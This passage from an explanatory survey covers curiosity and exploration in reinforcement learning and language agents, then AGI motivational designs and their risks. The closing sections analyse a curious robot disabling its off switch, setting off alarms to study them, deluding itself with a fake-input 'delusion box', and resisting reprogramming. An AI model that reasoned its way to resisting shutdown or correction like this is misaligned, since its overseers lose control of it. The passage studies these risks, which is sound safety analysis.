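Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, used an agent that generated its own training data. It was a version of Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, and it had up to three attempts at each task from the same starting point. After a failed attempt, it wrote notes on what had gone wrong, and it could read these and the record of the attempt before trying again. Training gave each action in the first attempt credit for later ones:

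credit = reward still to come in this attempt + 0.6 × reward in the second attempt + 0.36 × reward in the third

A failed first attempt could therefore earn credit if it helped the second succeed. The researchers compared this method, called LaMer, with ordinary reinforcement learning, giving both the same number of attempts. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by LaMer and by the strongest of four ordinary methods.

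| Task | Ordinary, first attempt | Ordinary, within three | LaMer, first attempt | LaMer, within two | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes to targets) | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop (finding products online) | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

In MineSweeper, the LaMer agent did about 8 points worse on the first attempt and 19 points better within three attempts. This is the same trade as giving up 0.3 to try machine B. In Sokoban the whole board is visible, so the gain must come from finding better plans rather than uncovering hidden information.

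The best factor for crediting later attempts depended on the task. It was 0.6 in Sokoban and Webshop, but 0.9 worked better in MineSweeper. LaMer also took about twice as long to train, because the attempts had to run one after another.

The objection about random data applies less here, but the language model's action sequences were most varied before training. Ordinary training removed much of this variety and LaMer kept more of it, so LaMer was partly preserving the model's existing ability to explore.

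### Scoring the best of several tries

Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, get exploration without giving the agent a memory of earlier attempts. Their objective, ReMax, scores a policy by its best result in several tries:

score = average, over what might be true, of the best result in M tries

Suppose a prize is behind door 1 with probability 0.75 and behind door 0 otherwise. With one try, the best policy always picks door 1 and wins 75% of the time. With M independent tries and a probability p of picking door 1 on each, the score is:

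0.75 × (1 − (1 − p)^M) + 0.25 × (1 − p^M)

For two tries, the best value of p is 0.75, which raises the score to 0.8125. For three tries, the best p is about 0.63. Always picking door 1 would win only 75% of the time, because repeating a failed choice adds nothing. A policy without memory has to choose at random to cover both doors, but an agent that remembered its first try could open the other door next and win every time.

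In most games an agent can't return to the same moment and try again, so Nishimori and colleagues use the agent's estimated value for each action instead. For a given action, training calculates:

credit = average of max(0, value of this action − best value among the other M − 1 tries)

If the agent already chooses its favorite action almost every time, one of the other tries has probably picked it too, so choosing it again earns little credit. The pressure to settle on one action therefore weakens as the agent becomes more predictable. M can also take fractional values, written m, where m = 1 is ordinary training and larger values produce more exploration.

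On four simplified Atari games, agents did best with m between 1.2 and 1.4. They outscored agents trained by PPO, the standard method the new one builds on, even when PPO had an RND novelty bonus or a bonus for unpredictable choices. In Craftax, a large survival game, an agent with m = 1.2 earned 11.87% of the maximum reward. PPO earned 9.31% without a bonus and between 11.66% and 11.85% with a bonus for unpredictable choices. Retrying therefore did about as well as that bonus in Craftax, without a separate term in the reward.

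More exploration did not always help. On ten full Atari games considered hard to explore, agents scored highest with m at 0.9 or 1.0, and scored lower with larger values of m or with a bonus for unpredictability.

A more basic limit is that the method's calculation needs a value for every possible action, which is practical only when there are few actions. Follow-up work by some of the same researchers extends the idea to continuous movements and language models. Nishimori and colleagues say the behavior they saw in the games looked more like random variation in actions than planned information-gathering. The method therefore shares the ε-greedy rule's weakness with long sequences of actions.

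By the definition used here, this counts as learned curiosity, because the agent gets no separate reward for exploring. It is a borderline case, though, because the designer chose an objective that favors variety and can adjust m much like the weight on a bonus.

### Letting a search write the rule

Alet and colleagues combined learned and built-in curiosity. They used a program to search for a curiosity rule, then added the finished rule to the reward of new agents, much as in the earlier search over 54,000 reward functions.

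Their main reason was that trained networks had so far transferred only between very similar tasks. A network that has learned to explore mazes can't control a walking robot, because its inputs and outputs are the wrong kind. A short program can work in both cases if it builds a suitable network for each task.

The search covered about 52,000 programs of up to seven operations. The researchers tested half of them, which took 13 days of computing time on graphics processors. Each program supplied the reward for an agent in a simple room, and the researchers ranked the programs by how many different squares the agent visited. This first search therefore selected for exploration, and task reward came in only later. About 0.5% of the programs did clearly better than the rest.

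The best one trains a network to predict the agent's actions from its observations. It gives a high reward when the prediction changes sharply from one step to the next, so the agent seeks moves between situations in which it tends to act differently. The researchers knew of no earlier proposal for this rule and thought people might have dismissed it as too simple.

A second search, in a game about landing a spacecraft, looked for a way to combine curiosity with task reward. When the intrinsic reward i is small, the winning formula is roughly:

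reward = i² + (1 − t/T) × i + (t/T) × task reward

Here t is the agent's age and T is the length of its life. The agent starts out driven almost entirely by curiosity and ends up mostly pursuing the task. The search produced a bonus that fades with time, and Dai and colleagues later found that they also had to remove their bonus during training.

The 16 best rules from the simple room also worked on two simulated robots that learn to move. They did about as well as three published curiosity rules and much better than constant or random rewards. This is good evidence that a discovered rule can transfer widely, but not that automated search finds better rules than people do. Researchers have continued to use hand-written rules. In 2026, Nishimori and colleagues used RND in their experiments, as did Punjwani and Goldblum.

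### How widely language-model agents explore

The results so far come from training that researchers set up to encourage exploration. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested how much of an unfamiliar environment existing agents discover. They placed language models in three text-based worlds (a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game), gave them no task, and told them to explore freely for up to 100 steps. They then measured what share of a list of places, objects and possible actions the models found.

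They then gave each explorer's findings to Qwen3-4B and measured how much its success at tasks changed. The table shows averages over the three worlds.

| Explorer | Share discovered | Change in task success, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after task training | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after task training | 18.8% | −0.8 |
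| Llama 3.1-8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Training on task reward alone made both Qwen models explore less. In the laboratory, Qwen2.5-7B stopped after an average of 7 steps, compared with 63 before training. Poor exploration was worse than no exploration, because incomplete notes misled the model that used them.

The conditions Rentschler and Roberts set out would predict this result, even though it appears to contradict theirs. The task reward in this study was for completing a single run, so the agent got no credit for discoveries that would help in a later attempt. The result also partly reflects how the agent follows instructions, since task training may have taught it to finish quickly, and it may have kept doing so when asked to explore. Claude Opus 4.5 explored these worlds very thoroughly on request, but the test does not show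 what in its training made it do so.

*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) likewise attributes poor exploration to weak incentives. Its agents missed much about their environments, mainly because they explored too little rather than because they had trouble retrieving what they had stored. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) also reports that reinforcement learning narrows what agents try in unfamiliar settings, but attributes this to a poor understanding of how those settings work. It proposes teaching the model about the environment's states and rules before reinforcement learning begins. Both explanations could be right, since an agent that can't interpret what it sees will gain little from exploring more.

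Ye and colleagues then rewarded exploration directly. For every five practice runs on tasks, the agent had one run in which its reward was the share of the list it discovered. With task training alone, Qwen3-4B's success rate was 73.9%. Adding the exploration runs raised it to 77.2%, or 79.5% when the model could explore before starting a task. Without the exploration reward, exploring first made almost no difference.

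The reward also changed how agents behaved when they failed. Agents trained only on the task repeated themselves in 63.4% of their actions and never recovered from an error, while those also trained with the reward repeated themselves in 24.9% and recovered 20.1% of the time. The gain depended on researchers preparing a list of things worth finding for each training environment.

This is evidence for a built-in drive over ordinary task training, but not over meta-reinforcement learning. Ye and colleagues did not test an agent that got credit for later attempts, and Jiang and colleagues did not test an exploration bonus. Both groups used Qwen3-4B and the same household world, so comparing the two methods directly would be fairly easy.

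### When learned curiosity is likely to fail

Rare rewards are the most serious obstacle. Suppose machine B is good in only one game in 1,000, but each game lasts 10,000 rounds. Trying B once is worthwhile, because the game is much longer than the 999 rounds needed to make a trial worthwhile on average. But if the agent trains on 500 games, there is a 61% chance that B is never good in any of them. Every trial of B then looks like a mistake, and the agent learns to stop trying it. Even if B is good in one game, the agent can learn this only if it happens to try B in that game.

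A novelty bonus avoids this problem, as it did in Montezuma's Revenge, because it rewards the agent for trying B regardless of the reward B itself gives. Learned curiosity needs another source of early successes, such as random data, human examples or a model that already behaves in varied ways.

Learned curiosity can also fail on tasks unlike those in training. An agent that has practiced only on games of 100 rounds may learn to try every new machine once. In a game of three rounds, this habit lowers its expected total, just as a fixed bonus did. Training on games of many lengths could teach the agent to check how many rounds remain, but only if the designer thought to vary the length.

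Jiang and colleagues tested a mild version of this. They trained agents on four kinds of household chore, and those trained with LaMer then succeeded at these chores between 89.5% and 100% of the time. On two kinds they had not practiced, the LaMer agents succeeded 81.0% of the time at cooling an object and 50.2% at putting away two objects, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for agents given ordinary training. What the agents learned with LaMer therefore carried over, but cooling an object is similar to heating one, which was among the practiced chores. For a much less familiar environment, a curiosity rule like that of Alet and colleagues may be a safer choice, because it keeps learning what is new there.

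Exploration is pointless if an agent has too little memory to retain what it finds. Good notes can help an agent make better use of a small memory. In MineSweeper, LaMer agents that kept only their written notes solved 80.5% of the boards within three attempts, compared with 69.5% for agents that kept only the full record. But the agent must be able to keep notes of some kind, and the worm-hunting bird could not. The recency bonus helped the bird because the bonus depended on where the bird had recently been. A reward for eating worms does not include that information, and longer training would not add it.

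## Where whole AGI designs place curiosity

Most of the experiments described so far put a drive into an agent with a single kind of task. An AGI would have many goals at once, so anyone who designs a complete one has to decide whether curiosity is basic or follows from some other goal, whether the machine seeks as much novelty or information as it can get or only enough, and what happens when curiosity conflicts with something else. Researchers have made these decisions differently. Their designs are at least partly proposals, so they show how the parts could fit together but not which arrangement works best.

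### A fixed source of rewards

One approach is to divide the machine into a part that learns and a part that supplies rewards and never changes. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes a machine that learns a model of the world, uses it to imagine the results of possible actions, and chooses the actions with the lowest expected cost. The cost measures the machine's "discomfort" and has two kinds of terms:

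cost = Σ uᵢ × ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ × TCⱼ(s)

Here s is the state of the world, real or imagined. The IC terms make up the intrinsic cost, and each one is a basic drive, such as avoiding damage or keeping the battery charged. The designer writes them once, and training never changes them. The TC terms form the critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic cost. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) describes the critic as the part through which culture, norms and other people influence the machine. Another module, the configurator, sets the weights u and v to suit the current task.

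LeCun lists curiosity as a drive that designers may include in the intrinsic cost so that the world model trains on as many different situations as possible. Curiosity would then be built in. Designers would include it to help train the world model, but the machine would seek novelty because novelty lowers its cost.

He does not settle on what the drive should measure. In one passage, the cost falls when the machine meets a new situation. In another, curiosity directs the machine to situations where its predictions are inexact or uncertain. The two measures can lead to very different behavior, since a machine that seeks inexact predictions could watch a noisy television forever.

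Curiosity also fits awkwardly into a fixed intrinsic cost. Each term of the intrinsic cost depends only on the state of the world, and an empty room may be in the same state on the hundredth visit as on the first. To tell the visits apart, a curiosity term needs information from the machine's memory or its world model, both of which change as it learns. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be unchangeable so that the machine cannot drift toward bad behavior. Unlike a fixed rule for pain, which will keep penalizing much the same things, a fixed rule for curiosity will send the machine to different places as it gains experience.

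How strong a machine's drive to explore should be depends partly on how much it can learn about the world by watching and how much it has to learn by acting. LeCun leaves this question open. If a machine can learn most things from video, it has less need to explore.

Steven Byrnes, who expects a large search over designs to rediscover curiosity, divides an AGI along similar lines in *Two subsystems* (last revised in 2026), a chapter of his online series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*. He uses the brain as his model. In his account, the Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume, including the cortex. It starts out producing useless output and learns from experience. The rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, is the Steering Subsystem, which does not learn in this way and, among other functions, sends rewards to the Learning Subsystem. In his simplified example,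 a squirrel's cortex may learn in much the same way as a person's, but the squirrel learns to bury nuts because its Steering Subsystem rewards that.

Byrnes sorts drives into three groups: those that general intelligence requires, other human drives such as hunger and social instincts, and drives that no animal has, such as one to increase a company's bank balance. He expects every AGI to have the first group, and he lists curiosity there with a question mark. He reasons that a system that starts out knowing nothing cannot yet work out what would be useful to learn.

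As evidence, he cites the success of curiosity in Montezuma's Revenge and the apparently innate curiosity of humans. The evidence from games is weaker than it looks, because a novelty bonus gave no overall advantage across the larger set of Atari games that Chen and colleagues tested. His main argument also applies less strongly to a system that has already learned from human writing, because it knows a good deal before it starts exploring.

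Curiosity alone might not be enough either. Byrnes imagines an AGI that spends eternity finding patterns in the shapes of clouds, or running Rule 110 (a very simple program that generates complex patterns) in its head, while ignoring people and technology. He suggests adding a drive to pay attention to things like human faces and speech, as newborns seem to have. Curiosity would lack direction partly because the Steering Subsystem has no direct access to concepts that the learning part of the system has acquired, such as debt or engineering, so a designer can't easily make it reward curiosity about engineering. A reward for novelty or surprise needs no such concepts, but it applies equally to clouds and everything else.

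In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes objects that LeCun offers only a few vague ideas about what the intrinsic cost should include. He thinks curiosity would give a machine a reason to seek control over its situation, but he doubts that designers can leave curiosity out, because the machine might not work without it.

### Curiosity from scarce resources

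Steunebrink, Koutník and colleagues (2013), in *Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious*, argue that curiosity follows from the need to use limited resources well. Any real machine has limited energy, input and time, so it should learn to make better use of all three. Energy includes memory, and time is measured by an outside clock. Input is everything the machine has observed, and it is limited because no machine can observe everything at once.

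| Resource | Name for using less of it | Name for the drive to do so | Activity that obtains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Efficiency | None in English | Work |
| Input | Learning | Curiosity | Play |
| Time | Effectiveness | None in English | Dream |

"Using less input" means compressing the observations the machine has made, not making fewer of them. A machine that stores every observation will run out of memory, but it needs to store something to do more than react to the present. By finding regularities, it can keep more in the same space and use what it has learned to save energy and time on later tasks.

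The reward for curiosity in this design is compression progress, which Schmidhuber, one of the paper's authors, had proposed earlier. This reward follows only partly from scarcity. A shortage of memory gives the machine good reason to compress the observations it already has, but not to look for more. The robot that found the pattern in the blinking light saved memory, but a robot that had never looked at the light would have used none on it.

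To get from compression to exploration, Steunebrink and colleagues also explicitly assume that the world has regularities, and that those a machine discovers today may help with unknown tasks later. This assumption is reasonable, and it resembles the argument formalized in the optimal reward problem. It gives the designer a reason to want a curious machine, but the machine gets its reward for each discovery whether or not the discovery ever proves useful. By the definitions used here, the machine therefore has a built-in drive.

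The same paper describes another route to exploration, which comes closer to a real derivation. It uses AERA, an AGI architecture from a European project on learning social skills by watching people. AERA stores its knowledge as small models of the form "if A happens, B will follow". It can use a model forward to predict B, or backward to work out that it should bring about A to get B.

When a chain of models has proved useful and reliable, AERA can translate it into compiled code that does the same thing faster. The researchers compare this to tying a shoelace, which might take ten seconds at first and three after practice. But compiling takes resources and the compiled code is hard to inspect, which is a reason for the machine to test doubtful models before compiling them.

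Suppose one of the robot's models predicts that pressing a switch will turn on a light, and the robot's confidence in this model has been changing quickly. To save time later, the robot makes it a goal to press the switch and sees what happens. AERA can eventually compile the model if the light comes on each time, or delete the model if it doesn't.

The robot uses a simple sign, a rapid change in confidence, to choose which models to test, and does not estimate how much time each test would save. Its exploration derives from a drive to use resources better, but the designers build in that drive, and no user's goal requires it.

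Steunebrink and colleagues say curiosity was not one of the principles on which they built AERA. They later found that AERA lacked a method for choosing what to explore but already had the parts needed to add one. They had a working prototype of AERA and expected the addition to speed up learning, but their paper reports no test of the addition.

### Goals that outlive their reasons

AERA's designers took their definition of intelligence from Pei Wang, whose reasoning system NARS also has to work with too little knowledge and too few resources. *A General Theory of Intelligence*, a book on the theory behind NARS, explains that people give the system its original goals and it derives others from them, so it does not need a fixed list of drives. A designer could make curiosity basic by giving NARS the original goal of learning new things, but NARS could also derive something like curiosity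 from a goal that has nothing to do with learning.

Suppose a robot's original goal is to deliver parcels. The robot believes that shortcuts make deliveries faster and that it can find shortcuts by looking behind unmarked doors. It can therefore derive the goal of looking behind unmarked doors. At this stage the new goal is purely instrumental.

Before acting on a derived goal, NARS updates its desire-value, a number that measures how desirable the result would be given all the goals it has considered so far. If people have told the robot to leave closed doors alone, that goal lowers the desire-value of looking. The robot pursues only results with a high enough desire-value. This protects against some conflicts between goals, but only those the robot has had the time and knowledge to notice.

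The system also does not keep a permanent link between a derived goal and its source. Storing every link would take too many resources, and a derived goal can remain useful after its source is gone, because other goals may need it. The robot might therefore keep looking behind doors after the last delivery, or even when looking makes a delivery late. The book calls this goal alienation. The concept builds on an idea the psychologist Gordon Allport described in 1937. The book's examples are art, music and games, which people now do for fun, whatever purpose they first served.

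Goal alienation is a possible answer to MIRI's argument that an agent has no reason to start enjoying discovery if it already estimates what discoveries are worth. MIRI may be right that such an agent would never choose to value discovery for its own sake, but an agent like NARS could come to value it just by losing track of why it was investigating things. The habit of investigating might not last, because NARS lowers the priority of goals that take a lot of effort or stray from its other goals, and removes low-priority ones.

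The book goes further and claims that goal alienation is inevitable in any truly intelligent system, so banning it would mean banning intelligence. Its argument shows only that a system with limited resources cannot keep every link between goals. Such a system could still keep the links for its most important goals, or check from time to time whether an old goal still serves a purpose. MIRI's superintelligence would also have far more memory than a person, so it could more easily remember the reasons for its goals.

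### How much curiosity is enough

LeCun's machine always seeks a lower value of its cost function, and Steunebrink and colleagues want theirs to keep improving even when its resource use is already acceptable. In *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, Mikeda and Goertzel (2026) instead propose an agent that seeks only enough of each thing it needs. They combine OpenPsi, a model of needs and moods that draws on a psychological theory, with MetaMo, a framework meant to keep an agent's motivations stable.

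Their agent works through conversation and software tools. Its needs include being competent, staying on good terms with the user, keeping within legitimate bounds and reducing uncertainty. It tries to keep each need within an acceptable range, much as a body regulates its temperature. The urge to do something about a need is:

urge = ω × φ(t − n)

Here t is the target, n is the current level, and ω is the importance of the need. The function φ is a curve that can make a large gap count for much more than a small one. (The paper calls n a deficit, but the formula makes sense only if n is the current level. Otherwise, the urge would shrink as the deficit grew.)

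Suppose n measures how well the agent understands a request, from 0 to 1, and the target is 0.8. Mikeda and Goertzel do not specify a curve, but φ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−10(x − 0.3))) fits their description. If ω is 1, the urge is 0.95 when understanding is at 0.2, 0.12 at 0.7, and 0.02 at 0.9. The agent's urge to investigate therefore fades as it comes to understand the request.

A target range prevents some excessive exploration, but only if the agent can reach it. If the agent's measure of understanding includes uncertainty about the next picture on a noisy television, it will never reach the target, and the urge will stay high however long it watches. The designer still has to choose a measure that excludes uncertainty due to pure chance.

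A need to reduce uncertainty also differs from a liking for novelty. An agent with only the need to reduce uncertainty can satisfy it by staying in a familiar place that it understands. Mikeda and Goertzel therefore give their example research assistant, ResearchAgent, separate goals for curiosity, novelty and reducing uncertainty, though they don't provide formulas for the first two. When asked to summarize research on sleep and memory, ResearchAgent asks the user to narrow the topic before it starts searching, because this reduces uncertainty and also serves its goals of competence and legitimacy.

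The agent scores each possible action by adding up contributions from all its goals:

contribution of a goal = weight × average support × (1 − objection)

The average is a geometric mean, so one strong reason can't fully make up for a weak one. If a search has support of 0.9 and 0.4 under the curiosity goal, the average is 0.6. With a weight of 1 and no objection, curiosity contributes 0.6 to the score. An objection of 0.95 cuts this to 0.03.

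Mikeda and Goertzel intend strong objections, especially those about safety or legitimacy, to work almost like a veto. But the formula as written applies each objection only to the goal it belongs to, while a veto would have to apply to the whole score. If the objection to a search counts only under legitimacy, curiosity still adds its full 0.6, and the search may be chosen anyway.

Above the ordinary goals are two broader ones that pull against each other. Individuation favors keeping the agent stable, coherent and within safety limits. Transcendence favors exploration, growth and change. When transcendence and curiosity are high, the agent searches more widely for ideas, and when individuation and legitimacy are high, it demands stronger evidence. The two broader goals also control how quickly the agent's motivations can change:

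α = α₀ × (1 − individuation) + β₀ × transcendence

At each step, the agent's motivational state moves a fraction α of the way toward its new value. Suppose α₀ is 0.4 and β₀ is 0.2. With individuation at 0.9 and transcendence at 0.1, the state moves 6% of the way. Swapping the individuation and transcendence values raises this to 54%.

In *Open-Ended Motivations*, Goertzel describes transcendence as a system's growth into something its earlier versions could not have understood. This is broader than curiosity, since an agent could learn a lot about the world without changing itself much. He accepts that transcendence contradicts the goal of remaining the same individual, but thinks an open-ended intelligence should pursue both. He also favors letting a system refine its own reward function, whereas LeCun wants the basic drives fixed.

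The conversational design is still a proposal. Mikeda and Goertzel say they have neither a fully validated theory nor a complete working system. They also have not finished connecting their scoring rule to MetaMo's guarantee that small disturbances will not grow into large changes in behavior.

### Deciding when to explore

The designs also differ in how they settle conflicts between curiosity and other goals.

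| Design | Source of curiosity | Limit on curiosity | What settles a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's 2022 design | Optional term in a fixed cost | None stated | Weights that change with the task |
| Byrnes's brain-like AGI | Reward from the fixed part | None stated | Strength of the competing rewards |
| AERA | Reward for compression and tests of doubtful models | None stated | A schedule |
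| NARS | An original goal or a derived one | None fixed | Desire-values and priorities |
| OpenPsi with MetaMo | Explicit needs and goals | A target range | Scores and two broader goals |

In most of these designs, curiosity can conflict with other goals when the system chooses each action. Steunebrink and colleagues instead set aside separate time for curiosity, in a schedule they call Work-Play-Dream.

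During Work, the machine puts all its resources into goals set by a user and relies on its existing knowledge. It records surprising events for later but does not explore. Play begins when the machine has no goals left or has no method for achieving the ones it has. It looks for things that are new but learnable, while a person stays nearby, ready to switch it off or suggest something more useful. Dream is for times when nobody can supervise, such as lunch breaks or nights. The machine disconnects from the outside world, works through the surprises it has stored, compiles reliable skills and, if time remains, invents goals for the next period of Play. The three activities can overlap, but the researchers expect a machine will rarely have enough resources for all three at once.

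Under this schedule, a delivery robot will not make a parcel late by stopping to look behind a door, but it will also miss some exploration that would help its work. Suppose a robot is playing slot machines for a user and machine A pays steadily. The robot already knows how to earn money, so it never tries machine B, even with a hundred rounds left. This does no harm if it can try B during Play, but a robot may be able to learn some things only on the job, and one with an endless queue of parcels might never get to play. Steunebrink and colleagues allow that a machine can sometimes explore while solving a task, but they think limits on resources, or on where the machine can be, will usually prevent it.

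In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) want the machine to decide for itself when to explore. System A learns by observing, and System B learns by acting. System A can give System B an intrinsic reward for prediction error, uncertainty or novelty, so that System B explores at first and switches to exploiting once the machine is confident. A controller, System M, manages both. It monitors these signals and others, such as pain and energy levels, and follows a fixed table of rules for when to explore, plan or act. Its job is similar to that of the configurator, which LeCun called the most mysterious part of his earlier design.

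Dupoux and colleagues suggest finding this table through a process modeled on evolution instead of having people write it by hand. An outer search would adjust System M and the starting state of the other two systems. Like the curiosity rules that Alet and colleagues found, the result would come from a search but be built into each new machine. The design is still only a blueprint. Dupoux and colleagues note that intrinsic rewards have worked in video games but that their use in robotics remains limited.

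System M can choose the right moment to explore only if the signals it receives are accurate, as Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge. A rule that starts exploration only in response to uncertainty or error does not correct a bad prior. An agent that plays slot machine A because it is wrongly confident that B pays poorly will show neither uncertainty nor error, so the rule will not prompt it to try B.

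## The dangers of wanting novelty for its own sake

An agent with a task and a built-in drive for novelty sometimes has to choose between them, and it does the task less well when it chooses novelty. A strong drive can also give the agent reasons to take risks, gather resources and resist people who try to stop it.

### When novelty outbids the task

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends working and 1.2 the first time it examines each object, which also takes one step. If there are ten new objects and later rewards count for slightly less, the robot examines all ten before it starts work, so its task score after 100 steps is 90 instead of 100. If the supply of new objects is endless, the robot never works. After 100 steps its total reward is 120, more than the 100 it would have earned by working, but its task score is 0.

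An agent can create a nearly endless supply of novelty by rearranging old things. Twenty parcels on a shelf can be placed in about 2.4 × 10^18 different orders, and a robot that tried one every second would need about 77 billion years to see them all. Whether it would want to depends on the formula used to measure novelty. An exact count treats every order as new, while a pseudo-count might soon treat them all as familiar.

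Lowering the bonus for a new object from 1 to 0.9 makes the robot examine objects only if that helps its work. But even a small bonus can outweigh the task reward when task rewards are rare, which is when designers mostly add bonuses. If work earns a reward of 1 only at every tenth step, it averages 0.1 a step, and a bonus of 0.2 is already too high. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states the general condition for a harmless bonus. In every situation, the actions that are best for the task must still be equally good once the agent counts its future intrinsic reward, and every other action must still be worse. An ordinary exploration bonus does not guarantee this.

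A novelty bonus that is harmless at first can also become harmful as the agent gets more capable. If the robot initially needs five steps to find each new object, exploring yields a reward of only 0.24 per step, so the robot does its work. Once it can find or make a new object in one step, exploring yields 1.2 per step and the robot stops doing its work, although nobody has changed its reward function.

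Some people expect something like this to happen to AGI in general. They point out that evolution shaped humans for survival and reproduction, yet people spend years on puzzles, novels and mountain climbing, and often care more about these than about anything useful. An AGI might do most of its learning after its designers finish training it, when no task reward would correct it and its behavior would depend on the drives it already had. On one version of this view, a preference for intrinsic rewards would be a sign that a machine had become generally intelligent.

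The agent that Chen and colleagues trained is a counterexample to that last claim, because it kept leaving its task to look at red dots and was nowhere near general intelligence. The rest of the argument is stronger, but it conflates two kinds of agent. An agent that plans to maximize a fixed sum of task and novelty reward neglects its task only if the weight given to novelty, the supply of novelty or the agent's own abilities mean that seeking novelty brings a larger total reward. The designer can at least try to calculate when that will happen.

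An agent shaped by training is harder to predict. Training strengthens the tendencies that led to reward, but it doesn't necessarily make the agent want the reward itself. A novelty bonus might produce a liking for new things, a habit of checking corners, or no noticeable effect. The same uncertainty applies to the task reward, so a designer can't assume that the agent will prioritize the task just because the task reward had the larger weight in training. The comparison with humans supports this caution, but not the prediction that intrinsic rewards will usually have the stronger influence.

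### Resources and interruption

Many final goals give an agent reasons to want the same things, such as energy, money, computing power and continued operation, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. A drive for information fits this pattern closely, because an agent can collect more observations with more sensors, learn more from them with more computing power, and keep learning only while it is switched on.

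Suppose a robot learns 5 bits an hour and could disable its off switch in 12 minutes, missing 1 bit of learning while it does so. If it estimates a 10% chance that someone will switch it off and it will lose 100 hours of operation, its expected loss is 50 bits. If only information matters, it should disable the switch.

The calculation is nearly the same for a robot whose goal is to deliver as many parcels as possible. At six parcels an hour, it gives up 1.2 deliveries to disable the switch and saves 60 on average. But if it has only ten parcels left and no other goal, it would lose just one delivery to the switch on average, so it should leave the switch alone. So should a curious robot with only 8 bits left to learn. An agent's reason to resist therefore depends mainly on how much it still expects to gain, and curiosity is dangerous in this way because there is so much to learn in a rich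 world. An agent that looks only one step ahead has little reason to resist under either goal, because it doesn't foresee the loss.

These calculations show what reasons the robot has to disable the switch, but they don't predict whether it will. They leave out whether the robot knows how to do it, whether people would notice, and whether anything in its objective counts against it.

Curiosity does add some problems of its own. If an agent is rewarded for entering rooms it has rarely visited, a rule against entering one room keeps the reward for that room at its maximum, while the reward for each permitted room falls with every visit. Curiosity can also give an agent a reason to trigger safeguards, because the agent can learn a good deal about an alarm by setting it off. However, a curious agent has a reason to preserve what it has not yet studied, unlike an agent that wants only parcels.

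### The delusion box

Instead of dealing with the real world, a capable agent might take control of its own inputs so that its sensors report whatever satisfies its goal. Ring and Orseau studied this possibility in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), using a hypothetical device called a delusion box. Every observation passes through the box before reaching the agent, and the agent can write the box's program. At first the program leaves observations unchanged.

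They compared four ideal agents, all modeled on AIXI and differing only in what they want.

| Agent | What it wants | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A high reward signal | Makes the box report the maximum reward at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show a goal achieved, as early as possible | Makes the box show them, if that is quicker than achieving the goal |
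| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Makes the box produce something predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | To rule out as many possible worlds as it can | Avoids constant use of the box |

The reinforcement-learning agent starts to use the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be that probability, and let r be the average reward the agent expects without using the box if there is one. All rewards lie between 0 and 1. Using the box is worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), so the agent uses the box no later than when:

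P > 1/(2 − r)

When r is 0.5, the agent needs to be no more than 67% sure. That upper bound rises to 91% when r is 0.9, because honest work already brings a high reward.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from a false picture. Suppose such a robot doesn't know what is behind a door. It could program the box to show a room full of treasure, but it already knows what its own program will show, so it would have to open the door to rule out any hypotheses about the real room. The box also blocks real observations while it shows false ones, so using it all the time would stop the agent from learning.

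Ring and Orseau present this as an argument rather than a full proof, and it applies only to an optimal agent in a world without chance. Orseau and colleagues later dealt with chance by rewarding information gain. Limited computation is a separate problem, because a real agent might program its camera to show digits too complicated for it to predict. If the agent is rewarded for surprise, it could then keep earning reward by watching them, which is the "noisy television" problem.

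An agent can also avoid the delusion box without wanting knowledge. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends that the agent use its model of the world, instead of its raw observations, to calculate how well things are going. A parcel robot designed this way would not fake a picture of an empty mail room, because its model would still contain the undelivered parcels. The method requires an accurate model, but an agent with a bad model has worse problems anyway, like the person in the paper's example who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

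Ring and Orseau then made their agents mortal by letting the environment rewrite an agent's program. In the simplest case, the reinforcement-learning agent can either keep its program or become a simpleton whose box always reports 0. The box gives it the maximum reward as long as it keeps its program, so its best behavior is exactly that of an agent whose sole goal is to survive. The goal-seeking agent may look for a safe place to use the box, and Ring and Orseau suggest that it could make a place safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

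The knowledge-seeking agent has to explore and learn, so it does not end up pursuing survival alone. But it still needs to stop the environment from changing its program, since a changed agent might not go on learning intelligently. It therefore has the usual reason to resist people who want to correct it, even though it is the agent hardest to distract with false observations.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best choice for an AGI. Of the four agents they compare, it is the best at pursuing the objective its designer specified, but this benefits people only if that objective is good for them. Its objective gives no value to delivering parcels, just as KL-KSA's gives none to choosing the slot machine that pays better.

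### Dancing with skulls

A well-known example of risky curiosity comes from *Montezuma's Revenge*, the Atari game in which novelty bonuses helped most. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), which introduced the RND bonus, reports that agents with the bonus scored 8,152 on average, while agents trained by the same basic method without it scored 2,497. The average human score was 4,753.

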